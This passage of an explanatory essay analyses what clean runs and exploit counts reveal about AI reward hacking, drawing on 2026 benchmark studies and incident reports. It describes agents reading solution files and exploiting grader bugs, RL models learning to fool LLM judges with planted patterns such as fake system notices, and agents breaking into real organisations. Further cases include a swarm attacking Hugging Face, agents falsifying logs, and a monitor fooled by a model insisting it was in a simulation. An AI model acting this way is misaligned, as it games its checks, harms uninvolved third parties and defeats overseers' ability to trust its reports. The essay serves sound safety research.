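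Exploit rates for the 13 models ranged from 0% to 13.9%. Two Anthropic models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, had no recorded exploits. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which its developer trained by reinforcement learning directly from a base model, had the most.

Thaman's two-sided interval for the two models at zero has an upper bound of 1.3%, which fits a count of 275 observations per model. That count would consist of 240 steps (ten versions of each of the four jobs, with six steps each) and 35 chains, in which the agent has to complete steps in order. The bound treats every step as independent, but an agent that ignores the answer file in one step of a job may well ignore it in the other five for the same reason. If only whole jobs and chains were independent, there would be 75 observations, and the upper bound would be nearly 5%.

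The bound also holds only for jobs of the same difficulty. Thaman made a harder version of every step, with two to ten times as much data, tighter limits on time and memory, and more hidden checks. Agents that finished honestly needed a median of 23 tool calls on the harder versions, compared with 12 on the originals. Thaman says the available exploits are unchanged, although the harder versions also add decoy files, which might give an agent more to find.

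| Model | Exploit rate, standard jobs | Exploit rate, harder jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

Neither of the two rises from zero is statistically significant on its own. If the harder set had about as many observations as the standard one, a rate of 1.8% would mean five exploits, and chance would put all five in the same set about 6% of the time. But the rate rose for all 13 models, which would happen only once in 8,192 times if difficulty made no difference and each model's rate were equally likely to rise or fall.

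That figure overstates the evidence somewhat, because the models worked on the same jobs, and a few unusually tempting shortcuts in the harder set could have raised every model's rate. Still, the pattern is good evidence that models in general use more exploits on these harder jobs, and it would be surprising if the two Claude models were exceptions. How much their rates rose is very uncertain.

According to Thaman, agents turn to exploits when honest work becomes laborious compared with the shortcut. If so, some of the clean runs on standard jobs came from agents that had a shortcut available but didn't need it. The exploit rates also fit another explanation, that longer runs give agents more chances to find a shortcut they would have taken from the start. An agent that struggles for 23 tool calls opens more files than one that finishes in 12.

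The monitor may also have missed some exploits. Thaman read 50 runs that his monitoring rules had not flagged and found no exploits. By the rule of three, up to 6% of unflagged runs could still contain one. The monitor flagged about 6.5% of runs across all models and tasks, so an audit of this size can't rule out that it missed nearly as many exploits as it recorded.

### Solutions hidden in a game

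Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, made hacks easier to detect by planting the loopholes themselves. Their benchmark, Hack-Verifiable TextArena, has 21 text games that a model plays with access to a simulated file system. In some games, a file contains the solution, and the software records a hack whenever the model reads it. In others, the source code has a bug. For example, their version of Wordle, in which players guess a five-letter word, fills out any shorter guess with letters from the secret word.

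Roth and colleagues had five models play Wordle in series of ten games, with a solution file somewhere in the file system. The models remembered the earlier games in each series, and the researchers planned 20 series per model. GPT-5-Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all read the file in some series, but Alibaba's Qwen3.6-plus and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 never did.

The three models that hacked had often played several games first, and once a model had hacked, it almost always hacked again in later games. Salako and Zhao warned about this kind of clustering. If only the 20 series are independent, seeing no hacks leaves an upper bound of about 14% on the hacking rate per series, whereas 200 independent games would give a bound of 1.5% per game. A tester who cleared the model's memory before every game might also miss hacks that it discovers only in its fourth or fifth game.

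The two models that never read the file might have been honest, or might not have looked. Roth and colleagues ran a test that bears on this, hiding the solution at six levels of difficulty, with 30 series per model at each level. At the easiest level, the instructions told the model where the file was. At the next, the file was in the model's home folder among a few others, and the model only had to list the folder's contents to see it. Qwen3.6-plus and Kimi K2.5 read the file every time when told where it was, and never at the other five levels.

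The models' clean runs therefore look like failures to search for a solution file rather than unwillingness to read one. Unwillingness could still explain them if the models took being told about the file as permission to read it, which is a real possibility because the Wordle instructions didn't forbid reading other files.

The same two models did exploit other loopholes. In a wider comparison across all the games, Qwen3.6-plus exploited a planted bug in 50% of series and Kimi K2.5 in 40%. Each also read its opponent's secret instructions in about 30% of the two-player series. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 never read a solution file in that comparison but exploited a bug in 28% of series. A model's clean record on one loophole therefore does not reliably predict whether it will exploit another.

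There is also some evidence of restraint. When Roth and colleagues told models to play fair and avoid hacks, the hack rate fell for all five, though not to zero. The loopholes were just as easy to find as before, so the instruction must have stopped some models from using them or from looking for them. In one trace, Gemini 3.1 Pro noticed the Wordle bug, reasoned that exploiting it would break the rules, and went back to guessing. But it also kept investigating where the game stored the secret word, so "found and left alone" describes how it handled the bug but not its behavior as a whole.

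A model can also behave well because it has misunderstood its situation. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) had language models play small grid games designed to test safety. One game contains a tile that may switch the agent off, and a safe agent neither avoids nor disables it. Qwen3-235B-Thinking got the best safety score of the four models tested, but its reasoning showed that it mistook the tile for an object to collect. It walked onto the tile, was switched off, and concluded that it had picked the object up. A model that understood the tile better might well avoid or disable it.

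Not every test with a planted shortcut has a near-zero exploit rate. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), seven agents did machine-learning tasks on synthetic data, and judges classed 57.1% of the runs as reward hacking. Reminding the agents to care about the validity of their results lowered the rate by only 6.2 percentage points. Agents often submitted results they had recognised as invalid, so knowing that a shortcut is illegitimate isn't enough to stop them. Ulurmak and Kurban decline to pool results from tests with incompatible protocols. If someone averaged the 57.1% with Thaman's rates, the result would depend mostly on which tests they had chosen to include.

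### How training comes across a loophole

The agents in most of these experiments weren't learning from the score. When a model is being trained, a loophole can also go unused because reinforcement learning can strengthen only what the model already does at least occasionally. In another of Çağatan and Zhao's games, the agent earns points for crossing arrow tiles on its way round a track. The small models they trained soon stepped back and forth over a single arrow, and training reinforced this. Training couldn't reward full laps because the models never tried one. In the same way, it can't reinforce a loophole that a model never tries.

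Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, turned this idea into a prediction. They trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on mathematics problems and used a second language model as the judge that accepts or rejects each answer. Some judges of this kind accept an answer that contains only an opening brace, "{", or the words "Thought process:". Lyu and colleagues studied 14 such patterns, including random characters, the bare word "True", and fake system notices with orders to approve the answer.

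Their training method is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). In each step, the model writes eight answers to each of 32 problems, or 256 answers in all. Training then makes an answer more likely if the judge scored it above the average of its group of eight, and less likely if the judge scored it below. A pattern can therefore gain only if the model produces it and the judge accepts it. Exposure is the number of times per step that one would expect both to happen:

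exposure = 256 × p × a,

where p is the share of the model's answers that show the pattern, and a is the share of such answers that the judge accepts. Lyu and colleagues measured a by submitting each pattern to the judge on 471 problems. They measured p by sampling 4,000 answers from the model before training.

The clearest tests of the formula use pairs of patterns in which the model produces one more often and the judge accepts the other more often. The table gives one run for each of three pairs.

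| Pair | Pattern | Share of answers (p) | Acceptance rate (a) | Exposure | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claims to have used "advanced algorithms" | 2.13% | 61% | 3.33 | Exploited first, at step 60 |
| 1 | Claims that theorems prove the answer | 0.59% | 90% | 1.35 | Not exploited |
| 2 | "{" | 2.46% | 69% | 4.33 | Exploited first, at step 40 |
| 2 | "Thought process:" | 0.66% | 86% | 1.46 | Exploited later, at step 50 |
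| 3 | Claims that theorems prove the answer | 1.40% | 90% | 3.23 | Exploited first, at step 60 |
| 3 | Fake system notice | 1.87% | 30% | 1.43 | Not exploited |

In the first pair, the judge accepts the appeal to theorems 90% of the time, but the model mentions its advanced algorithms almost four times as often as it appeals to theorems. Mentioning algorithms therefore earns about 3.3 rewards per step (256 × 0.0213 × 0.61), against about 1.4 for theorems, so auditing only the judge would draw attention to the less rewarded pattern. Auditing only the model would be misleading in the third pair, where the appeal to theorems came first. The model produces the fake notice more often, but the judge accepts the appeal to theorems three times as often. Lyu and colleagues repeated each pair with a freshly prepared model, and the same pattern came first each time.

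All 14 patterns competed in the main experiment. The model hardly ever produces them unprompted, so Lyu and colleagues planted them. Before reinforcement learning, they trained the model to imitate 2,000 of its own correct answers, some of which they had replaced with the patterns. They rotated the doses across three starting models, so that each pattern made up 0.3% of the examples in one, 1.2% in another and 4.0% in the third. A pattern's dose was unrelated to how easily it fools a judge, so the two factors can be separated.

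The 36 main runs used seven judges and lasted 300 steps each. Three were controls with no planted patterns. Lyu and colleagues counted a pattern as exploited once accepted wrong answers of that kind had risen by at least five percentage points at two checks in a row. This happened in 12 runs, and in all 12 the first pattern exploited was the one with the highest exposure. That pattern had the highest acceptance rate in only 6 of the 12 runs and was the model's most frequent pattern in only 2. In 5 runs, it ranked first on neither factor alone.

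The result of 12 out of 12 is slightly weaker evidence than it seems, because the 12 runs began from only three starting models. The six runs with two patterns are a useful check, since each had its own starting model and Lyu and colleagues recorded their predictions beforehand. The acceptance rate is also useful by itself. In random pairs of one exploited and one unexploited pattern from the runs with the four main judges, the exploited pattern had the higher exposure 97.4% of the time and the higher acceptance rate 93.7% of the time. An audit of the judge alone gives a good idea of which patterns are dangerous, but it is much worse at predicting which one the model will exploit first.

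### Nineteen answers in 174,760

Before planting anything, Lyu and colleagues sampled 174,760 answers from the original model, and 19 of them showed any of the 14 patterns. Even if the judge accepted every such answer, the exposure would be only

256 × 19 ÷ 174,760 ≈ 0.028 rewarded uses per step.

That is one rewarded use in about 36 steps. In the main runs, the first pattern exploited had collected between 234 and 804 rewards before it counted as exploited. In a separate check with a judge built to be easy to fool, the number was about 300. At a constant 0.028 per step, collecting 300 rewards takes

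300 ÷ 0.028 ≈ 10,800 steps.

The training runs lasted 300 steps, long enough to expect about eight such answers. When Lyu and colleagues trained the original model against a judge they knew to be vulnerable, it produced five in 76,800 answers, and no pattern became dominant.

The estimate of 10,800 steps is rough. It may be too low, because the judge rejects some of the answers and the 19 cases cover all the patterns together, so any one pattern would collect rewards more slowly. But each reward also makes the pattern a little more common, so the rate would rise and shorten the time needed. In the experiments, the winning patterns collected rewards at up to 3.4 times their initial exposure. At that rate, 300 rewards would still take more than 3,000 steps. A pattern this rare might also never take hold, since the planted patterns tended to fade unless the judge accepted them.

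Whichever correction matters most, one should have expected 300 clean steps from a judge with a wide-open loophole. The three control runs also support this conclusion, since they used one of the most easily fooled judges and had no takeovers, while takeover occurred in all three matching runs with planted patterns. The judge and its loopholes were the same in both sets, so the clean controls are not evidence that the judge was hard to exploit.

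The clean steps don't show restraint in the model either. In the first two pairs in the table, the patterns made up only 60 of the 2,000 examples (3%), and the model was exploiting the judge within 60 steps. A developer who had relied on 300 clean steps could lose that protection by adding a small batch of contaminated data, without changing the judge.

### Hard problems and second loopholes

All the takeovers in the main runs happened on hard problems. Lyu and colleagues sorted problems by how often the original model solved them, then ran 12 pairs of training runs that differed only in whether the problems were hard or easy. In 7 pairs, the model exploited a pattern on the hard problems but none on the easy ones, and the reverse never happened. Some patterns on easy problems did not take over even with an exposure as high as 9.4, although 3.3 was enough on hard ones.

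The reason lies in how GRPO compares answers within a group. If the judge accepts a share q of a group of eight, each accepted answer gets an advantage, the number that determines how strongly training reinforces it, of

√(7(1 − q) ÷ (8q)).

An exploit's advantage is 2.47 if it is the only one of eight answers the judge accepts, but 0.35 if the judge accepts seven of them. In the early steps, the vulnerable judges accepted about a fifth of all answers to hard problems and nearly two-thirds of those to easy ones, so an accepted exploit's advantage was about 2.6 times as large on hard problems.

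Rejections count against a pattern, so on average training favours it only if the judge accepts it more often than the model's other answers. On easy problems, most of those other answers are correct, so a pattern that fools the judge 61% of the time does no better than honest work, and training doesn't favour it. On hard problems, where honest answers mostly fail, the judge accepts the same pattern much more often than honest work. The hard and easy problems in this experiment came partly from different sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole gap.

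Exploitation also rose with difficulty in the tests by Thaman and by Roth and colleagues, though for a different reason. Their agents weren't being trained during the test, so no advantage could build up. In all three experiments, honest work yields less reward when a task is hard, while the loophole yields as much as before. Clean runs on easy tasks are therefore weak evidence about hard ones, whether or not the model is still learning.

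Exposure before training predicts which loophole the model exploits first, but not what happens afterwards. In the second pair in the table, the model exploited "{" at step 40 and "Thought process:" at step 50, and by step 300 the second pattern had replaced the first. Once most answers in each group used the brace, the average acceptance rate rose towards the brace's 69%. The judge accepted "Thought process:" 86% of the time, so that pattern was now above average and became more common. This can happen only if the model still produces the second pattern. In the first pair, the appeal to theorems had disappeared from the model's answers before it could benefit from its 90% acceptance rate.

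Blocking one loophole may therefore just lead the model to exploit another. Lyu and colleagues repeated four runs with a fixed rule blocking one pattern, and the model exploited a different pattern in every run. In two of these runs, the rule blocked the pattern that had taken over originally, which delayed the first takeover by only 10 and 20 steps. In three of the four runs, the remaining pattern with the highest exposure took over. In the fourth, that pattern was a fake system notice, and its use stayed flat. The judge accepted it 30% of the time, barely above the 26% acceptance rate for the model's answers in general.

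### Where exposure may not be enough

In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies of errors by automatic graders and concluded that the kind of error matters more than its frequency. They found that random errors mostly slow learning, while wrongly accepted answers can stall or ruin training if the model can learn to trigger them. They describe arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues in which the damage followed the trigger's initial frequency multiplied by its advantage, which is close to the exposure formula. Training with a grader that wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python" reduced the model's success rate from 85.6% to 0.6%. When a trigger worked only half the time, the model didn't exploit it.

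Chance also plays a part. Gupta and Joshi report another experiment in which ten training runs used the same judge and differed only in their random numbers. Five of them collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the judge accepted. At that rate, a developer who did one run would have an even chance of seeing nothing wrong, and a developer who did three would see nothing wrong in any of them one time in eight.

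In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) carried out 325 training runs on programming problems and recorded when reward hacks reached at least half of a model's attempts. Models that hacked more often at the start did not always reach that point sooner, which is a reason for caution about drawing conclusions from a model's initial habits. The order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of attempts per problem all changed the timing, which also varied by chance when all three stayed the same.

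This doesn't contradict Lyu and colleagues' main result, because they compared patterns within a single run, where every pattern has the same training settings, while Deng and colleagues compared whole runs with different settings. Exposure may be a good guide to which loophole comes first but a weaker guide to when it comes. Lyu and colleagues' own data suggest this. In the six runs with two patterns, they predicted the right pattern every time, but it took over after only 62% to 73% of the predicted number of steps, which was still within the wide windows they had recorded in advance.

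Deng and colleagues fitted a simulator to a few runs of a smaller model, then used it to estimate the median step at which runs with new settings would reach the halfway mark. The average error was 11.3%, compared with 23.5% for estimates from five real runs with those settings. So even after five full training runs, a developer has only an approximate idea of when hacking usually becomes dominant.

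The exposure experiment covers little ground. Lyu and colleagues trained one model with 1.5 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, for 300 steps on mathematics problems with whole-number answers. They looked for 14 patterns that other researchers had already described. A larger model might discover a pattern outside the list, and nobody can calculate the exposure of a loophole they haven't thought of. They also planted the bad habit instead of letting the model discover it, so the experiment shows what training does with a habit the model already has, but little about how a model acquires one.

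### What each design can separate

All the designs rule out the explanation that a clean run had no loophole to exploit. They differ in how well they deal with the other three explanations.

| Experiment | Did the agent miss the loophole or leave it alone? | Could it have used the loophole unnoticed? |
|---|---|---|
| Thaman | The exploit rates fit both | Yes; the audit leaves room for exploits in up to 6% of unflagged runs |
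| Roth and colleagues | Telling the model where the file is helps to separate them | Not by reading a planted file, but possibly through a flaw that nobody planted |
| Lyu and colleagues | Sampling before training measures how often the model tries each pattern | Not with the 14 known patterns, but possibly with others |

In Lyu and colleagues' experiment, "leaving a loophole alone" could mean either that the model never exploited it or that the exploit never took over. The model may produce "{" five times in a training run, collect a few rewards, and never make a habit of it. Such a run is clean in the second sense, even though each accepted brace is an exploit. Anyone who reports that a training run was clean should say whether they counted answers or takeovers.

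Thaman's logs record every file an agent reads, so they could also show whether Claude Opus 4.5 usually opened the folder or script that contained the shortcut. If it did, its 0% exploit rate would be evidence of restraint. If it went straight to the task, the rate would mostly be evidence that it doesn't look around. Reading a file still wouldn't prove that the agent understood how to exploit the shortcut, as the grid game with the off-switch shows.

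The evidence is strongest for clean runs in which the system never came across the loophole. Qwen3.6-plus and Kimi K2.5 read the file as soon as they were told where it was, and the small mathematics model exploited its judge as soon as it was taught the patterns. There is much less direct evidence of a model that understands a loophole and reliably leaves it alone, mainly lower hack rates under instructions to play fair and a few traces like Gemini's. The company could easily add to this evidence by telling its agent that the checker is editable, asking it to play fair, and giving it a function that is very hard to write.

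## Incidents of 2026 and the number of runs behind them

In most of these experiments, researchers had planted the loophole or knew where it was. In July and August 2026, three organisations disclosed exploits nobody had planned, in which AI agents attacked real computer systems during tests of their hacking skills. The rate of such attacks is the number of runs with an attack divided by the number of runs in which one could have happened. The second number is much harder to establish for these incidents.

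### Ten runs in 122

The clearest figures come from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes an evaluation in which seven models attempted a hacking challenge on simulated networks over a total of 122 runs. In 10 of those runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the real internet against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented fake identities to press a maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting real-world harm.

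Ten runs in 122 is 8.2%, with a 95% interval of about 4% to 15% if the runs were independent. This average combines models with very different rates.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 21% | 10% to 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.1% to 15% |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8% |

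The five other models averaged only about nine runs each, and nine clean runs are compatible with a rate of more than a quarter. The zero in the last row is therefore weak evidence about any one of these models.

The runs were also not independent. AISI traces most of the 19 actions to one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent. An agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used what it had left. Some of the nine Mythos 5 runs might have been clean if an earlier agent had left nothing behind, so the uncertainty is wider than the intervals in the table.

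The conditions were unusual too. AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking because it wanted to measure the most the models could do. It had not told them to leave outsiders alone. In a number of runs, a mistake in the prompt made the task look impossible to solve within the rules. AISI doubts that this explains all of the behaviour, since some agents did the same when they had the instructions they needed. The 8.2% rate is for one kind of hard task under these settings, and AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely the behaviour is elsewhere.

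None of the agents broke out of AISI's sandbox. The safeguard that failed was the expectation that alignment training, which is meant to make a model respect its operators' intentions, would lead it to leave third parties alone without being told to. AISI now says containment should not depend on the model choosing not to test the boundaries.

### Six runs in 141,006, or seven in 481 million

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers far more runs. After OpenAI disclosed an attack by its agents, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs in which its models could have reached the internet. In six of them, a model had broken into a real organisation's systems. Four of the six runs hit the same organisation, so there were three victims. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration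 had left them with access.

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, nearly 2,000 times lower than AISI's rate. But AISI counted runs from a single evaluation that gave agents a hard task and open access, while Anthropic counted runs from many kinds of evaluation, and in most of them the model probably had no reason to look beyond its assigned target. The difference in rates therefore doesn't show that Anthropic's tests were 2,000 times safer.

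In a September follow-up, Anthropic (2026) reported that its first search had missed a set of transcripts (the full records of runs) that showed a fourth break-in, from January. It widened the search to 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found nothing else as severe.

| Population | Rate of runs with a break-in or comparable harmful action |
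|---|---|
| 141,006 runs in the first review | 1 in 23,500 |
| 9.2 million transcripts that Claude reviewed | 1 in 1.3 million |
| 481 million transcripts in the wider search | 1 in 69 million |
| Simulated repeats of a similar situation, Mythos 5 | about 4 in 5 |
| The same repeats, two newer models | about 3 in 10 |

The 481 million transcripts include training runs, logs of helper agents, and many evaluations unrelated to hacking. They are the right denominator for the share of Anthropic's records that contain a break-in, but they are nearly useless for predicting what will happen in the next misconfigured hacking test. The simulated repeats are more relevant to that prediction. Anthropic built a hacking task whose only solution lay outside the permitted targets, and Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of attempts.

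The two kinds of rate fit together as a product:

P(break-in) = P(situation) × P(break-in | situation).

If models broke in 80% of the time when the dangerous situation arose, an overall rate of one break-in per 23,500 runs would mean that the situation arose about once in 19,000 runs. This calculation is only illustrative, since several models were involved and a simulation may not match the real situation. But it suggests that break-ins were rare mainly because the situation was rare. Closing the open internet connection makes the situation less likely but doesn't change how often models break in when it arises.

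Instances of good behaviour also need to be compared with the total number of runs. In one of the six runs, an internal research model stopped after identifying its target as real. In July, Anthropic took this as a reason for cautious optimism, because the model was its most recent. Anthropic later replayed the run many times from shortly before that point, and the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of the replays.

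Anthropic points out that small chances of stopping could still add up. If a model had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, its chance of stopping within 120 actions would be 1 − 0.945^12, or 49%. But if the decisions are strongly correlated, a model that has gone on for 120 actions may never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which case is closer to the truth.

### Seven hundred agents and one attack

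The incident that set off Anthropic's review was an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The attack is unlikely to have been a false alarm, because Hugging Face and OpenAI investigated separately and found the same stolen credentials. OpenAI invited two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, to investigate. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep isolated had communicated on an improvised message board. About 700 of them took part in the attack.

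Of the agents that found the board, 58% attacked. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these evaluations and redacted the exact number. The share of all agents that attacked would be 3.5% if there were 20,000 and 0.8% if there were 90,000. Of the 533 agents that were already active on the board before the attack took off, over 90% joined.

The transcripts that OpenAI supplied can't resolve this, because most of them came from a search for agents that had used the board. They are good evidence of what those agents did there, but contain almost nothing about the tens of thousands that never found it, many of which may have had tasks they could solve. The benchmark authors estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks were impossible to solve in the intended way, and the agents that looked for ways to cheat and came across the board usually had impossible tasks.

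The 1,200 agents were not independent trials either, because about 95% of those involved in the attack were copies of one internal research model. OpenAI had trained that model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. OpenAI adds that the model's training overlapped with a time when agents already had an unintended message board, so the copies may have started with the same habit of using it.

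Communication linked the agents even more closely. One agent found working credentials and posted them. The next day it found a weakness in Hugging Face's systems. Another agent repeated the method and posted it, and participation rose from about 20% of the agents on the board to over 90%. One coordinating agent handed out roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Wijk and colleagues picked 30 agents at random and found that 9 had received work traceable to that coordinator. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to collect information for the others. If the first agent had found no credentials, there might have been no attack for most of the 700 agents to join.

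Statisticians adjust for this kind of dependence with an effective sample size. Let ρ be the correlation between any two agents' decisions to join, so that 0 means unrelated decisions and 1 means identical ones. Then n agents carry as much information about the underlying rate as

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent agents would. For 1,200 agents, a correlation of just 0.01 reduces the effective number to 92. A correlation of 0.1 reduces it to 10, and one of 0.5 to 2. Nobody can estimate ρ from a single swarm, since that requires several swarms to compare. But when participation jumps from 20% to 90% after one post, the correlation is probably not small.

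Dependence among the agents makes the attack weaker evidence about frequency, but no less serious. Suppose an average of 35 agents per launch attack an outside company. There could be 35 lone attackers in every launch, or a swarm of 700 in one launch out of twenty. In the second case, a tester would see nineteen clean launches for each attack, and the swarm could do far more than the lone agents. Wijk and colleagues think the group in the actual attack reached several milestones that even long-running single agents of similar ability probably could not have reached.

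Within hours, agents in the same evaluation also found a way to produce the correct answer to any of their tasks without doing the task. Many held back from submitting these answers because they believed a second grader would read their transcripts and disqualify them. OpenAI had no such grader, so the answers would have earned perfect scores. Someone who looked only at the scores might have thought these agents were honest, when they were looking for a way to cheat that the imaginary grader would also accept.

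### An exploit report without a denominator

People who hear about an exploit often learn only that it happened. Suppose a developer announces that its last 10,000 runs included at least one exploit, without saying how many. If the runs are independent, as the rule of three also assumes, an exploit rate of p produces at least one exploit in N runs with probability

1 − (1 − p)^N.

| True exploit rate | At least one in 122 runs | In 10,000 runs | In 10 million runs |
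|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 0.01% | 1.0% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 11.5% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 70.7% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

With 10,000 runs, the announcement is almost equally likely whether the rate is 0.1% or 1%, so it gives no reason to prefer either. It is about 100 times less likely if the rate is one in a million. Someone who started with equal probability on the three rates would end up with 49.8% on each of the higher two and 0.5% on the lowest. The announcement rules out a rate of zero and makes a tiny rate unlikely, but it is little help in choosing among larger rates.

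If the developer doesn't disclose the number of runs either, even a rate of one in a million becomes plausible again, because 10 million runs at that rate would almost certainly include an exploit. The reader can then rule out little besides a rate of zero. A count of the exploits would narrow the range much further. If the developer reported ten exploits in the 10,000 runs, a rate of 0.1% would fit well, and a rate of 1% could be ruled out because it would produce about a hundred.

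In *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents*, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler reaches a similar conclusion without calculations. It writes that two disclosures in nine days "do not establish an industry pattern" but do show that the risk is no longer hypothetical.

### Exploits that become news and exploits that nobody counts

Newspapers don't cover evaluations in which the agents did their tasks without attacking anyone. Clean runs become public only when a review like Anthropic's reports the total, so anyone who estimates the incident rate from headlines will overestimate it. Even within an incident, the clean cases attract less attention. One OpenAI agent refused to join the attack because it judged the activity malicious, and a reader had to ask for the agent's name in the LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents'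 behavior*.

Disclosures also cluster in time. Anthropic started its review because of OpenAI's disclosure, and Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that two testing organisations announced further cases on the same day in August. Anthropic's four incidents had begun as early as January, so part of the sudden rise in reported incidents that summer came from more people looking for them.

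Other exploits are counted late or not at all. The January break-in was counted as a clean run until August, and the two victims Anthropic managed to contact in July had noticed nothing. At OpenAI, agents had been leaving each other messages since May. In late June, an alert led staff to an evaluation in which agents were using a message board to coordinate, and the people on call advised that there was no need to stop it. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some of the signals could have triggered an earlier response.

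The number of published cases therefore depends on how many exploits developers notice and disclose, as well as on the exploit rate. If a developer notices half of all exploits and discloses half of those it notices, seven published cases represent 28 actual ones. Neither share is known for any of these organisations, and the records can also be unreliable. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified some of their own recorded actions in about 7% of the transcripts. The cases they found were small and obvious tests, but they acknowledge that they may have missed subtler ones.

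Ecologists estimate how many fish a search has missed by searching twice and looking at the overlap, and the same method works for incidents. If one search finds a cases, another finds b, and m cases turn up in both, the estimated total is a × b ÷ m. Anthropic's first search found three incidents, and the wider one found those three and one more. The estimate is therefore 3 × 4 ÷ 3 = 4, which would mean that no incidents are missing.

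However, the formula assumes that the two searches miss cases independently. Both of Anthropic's searches used AI models to read transcripts, and a transcript that misleads one model may mislead another. The people who designed the second search also already knew about all four incidents. Anthropic tested a new type of monitor on the old incidents and found that it would have missed the Mythos 5 break-in, because the model kept writing that everything around it was simulated and the monitor treated this as true.

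### How much weight the incidents deserve

These incidents deserve great weight partly because they surprised the people best placed to expect them. AISI had not anticipated behaviour of this extent and severity, and Anthropic had found no sign of it in its audits before release. The incidents involved two developers' models and three organisations' tests, so one company's carelessness can't explain them all. Real organisations were breached, and AISI says that in several of its own cases only human vigilance stopped the model from succeeding. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the three outside investigators, writing in a personal capacity, calls that attack "a major warning shot".

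In follow-up experiments, Anthropic edited the Mythos 5 transcript to make it clearer that the internet was real. The model then wrote more often that it might do harm, but continued about as often as before. It abandoned its plan to publish malicious software only when a message stated outright that the system was live and public. The systems attacked belonged to people who had never agreed to take part in a test, and even one break-in per 23,500 runs would mean about 43 per million.

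The argument for giving these incidents less weight is that they happened under conditions far from ordinary use. The developers and AISI had asked the agents to hack something, with the usual filters off. Many of the tasks could not be done honestly, and Anthropic's models had been misinformed about where they were. The model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was an internal prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. All four of Anthropic's incidents happened in environments built by the same partner, so they may be closer to one mistake than to four. Anthropic found that the filters on a later model would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth, and OpenAI says its production safeguards would have detected the Hugging Face attack. AISI sees no clear indication of similar activity outside testing.

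The claims about filters come from the companies that sell the models, which checked the filters against attacks they already knew about. The claims are still plausible, and they are a good reason not to apply AISI's 8.2% to ordinary customers. Anthropic has changed its view of its incidents. In July, it considered them closer to an operational failure than a model failure. By September, after replaying the transcripts, it attributed them partly to recklessness and biased reasoning in the models, which a better-configured network would contain but not remove.

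The argument from unusual conditions also has less force for developers than for their customers. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents with reduced safeguards, and developers will go on testing hacking skills with the filters off, because that is how they find out what a model can do. A developer planning the next such test is planning runs much like the ones that produced these incidents, and even a rate of one in 23,500 is high enough to justify cutting off the agents' internet access and watching them as they run. Customers whose assistants answer email behind working filters can take the incidents mostly as a reason to ask how well those filters have been tested.

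## Whether present exploits and clean runs predict future AI systems

Suppose the company write-protects its checker and, a year later, gives the work to a newer coding agent. The engineer's one exploit and the manager's 999 clean runs all come from the old agent working under the unprotected checker. Predicting anything from these runs requires an assumption about how closely the new agent and checker resemble the old ones.

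Exploits and clean runs go out of date for different reasons. Whether an action defeats a safeguard doesn't depend on who performs it. If the company had never protected the checker, any later agent with the same permissions could make the same edit, though it might be more or less likely to do so. The old exploit would still refute the universal claim. An exploit becomes much weaker evidence once somebody repairs the safeguard. Clean runs can become weaker evidence even if the safeguard doesn't change, because they depend on how well the agent searched, and a later agent may search better.

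Suppose an evaluator thinks a safeguard is 50% likely to have a loophole, and that the present agent would find and use it in one run out of 1,000. After 1,000 clean runs, her belief in the loophole should be

0.5 × 0.999^1000 ÷ (0.5 × 0.999^1000 + 0.5) = 0.269.

If the same agent stays in use, the chance of an exploit in its next run is 0.269 × 0.001, or about 0.03%. If it is replaced by an agent that would find and use the loophole in half its runs, the chance in the new agent's first run is 0.269 × 0.5, or about 13%, which is 500 times as high. The rule of three would have put the exploit rate below 0.3%, which is correct for the old agent but not for the new one.

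The engineer can't answer the manager just by predicting that some future system will exploit the new checker. Unless she specifies a period and conditions, no number of clean runs could refute her prediction. Herley criticized many security claims for the same reason.

### A network that held until the next model

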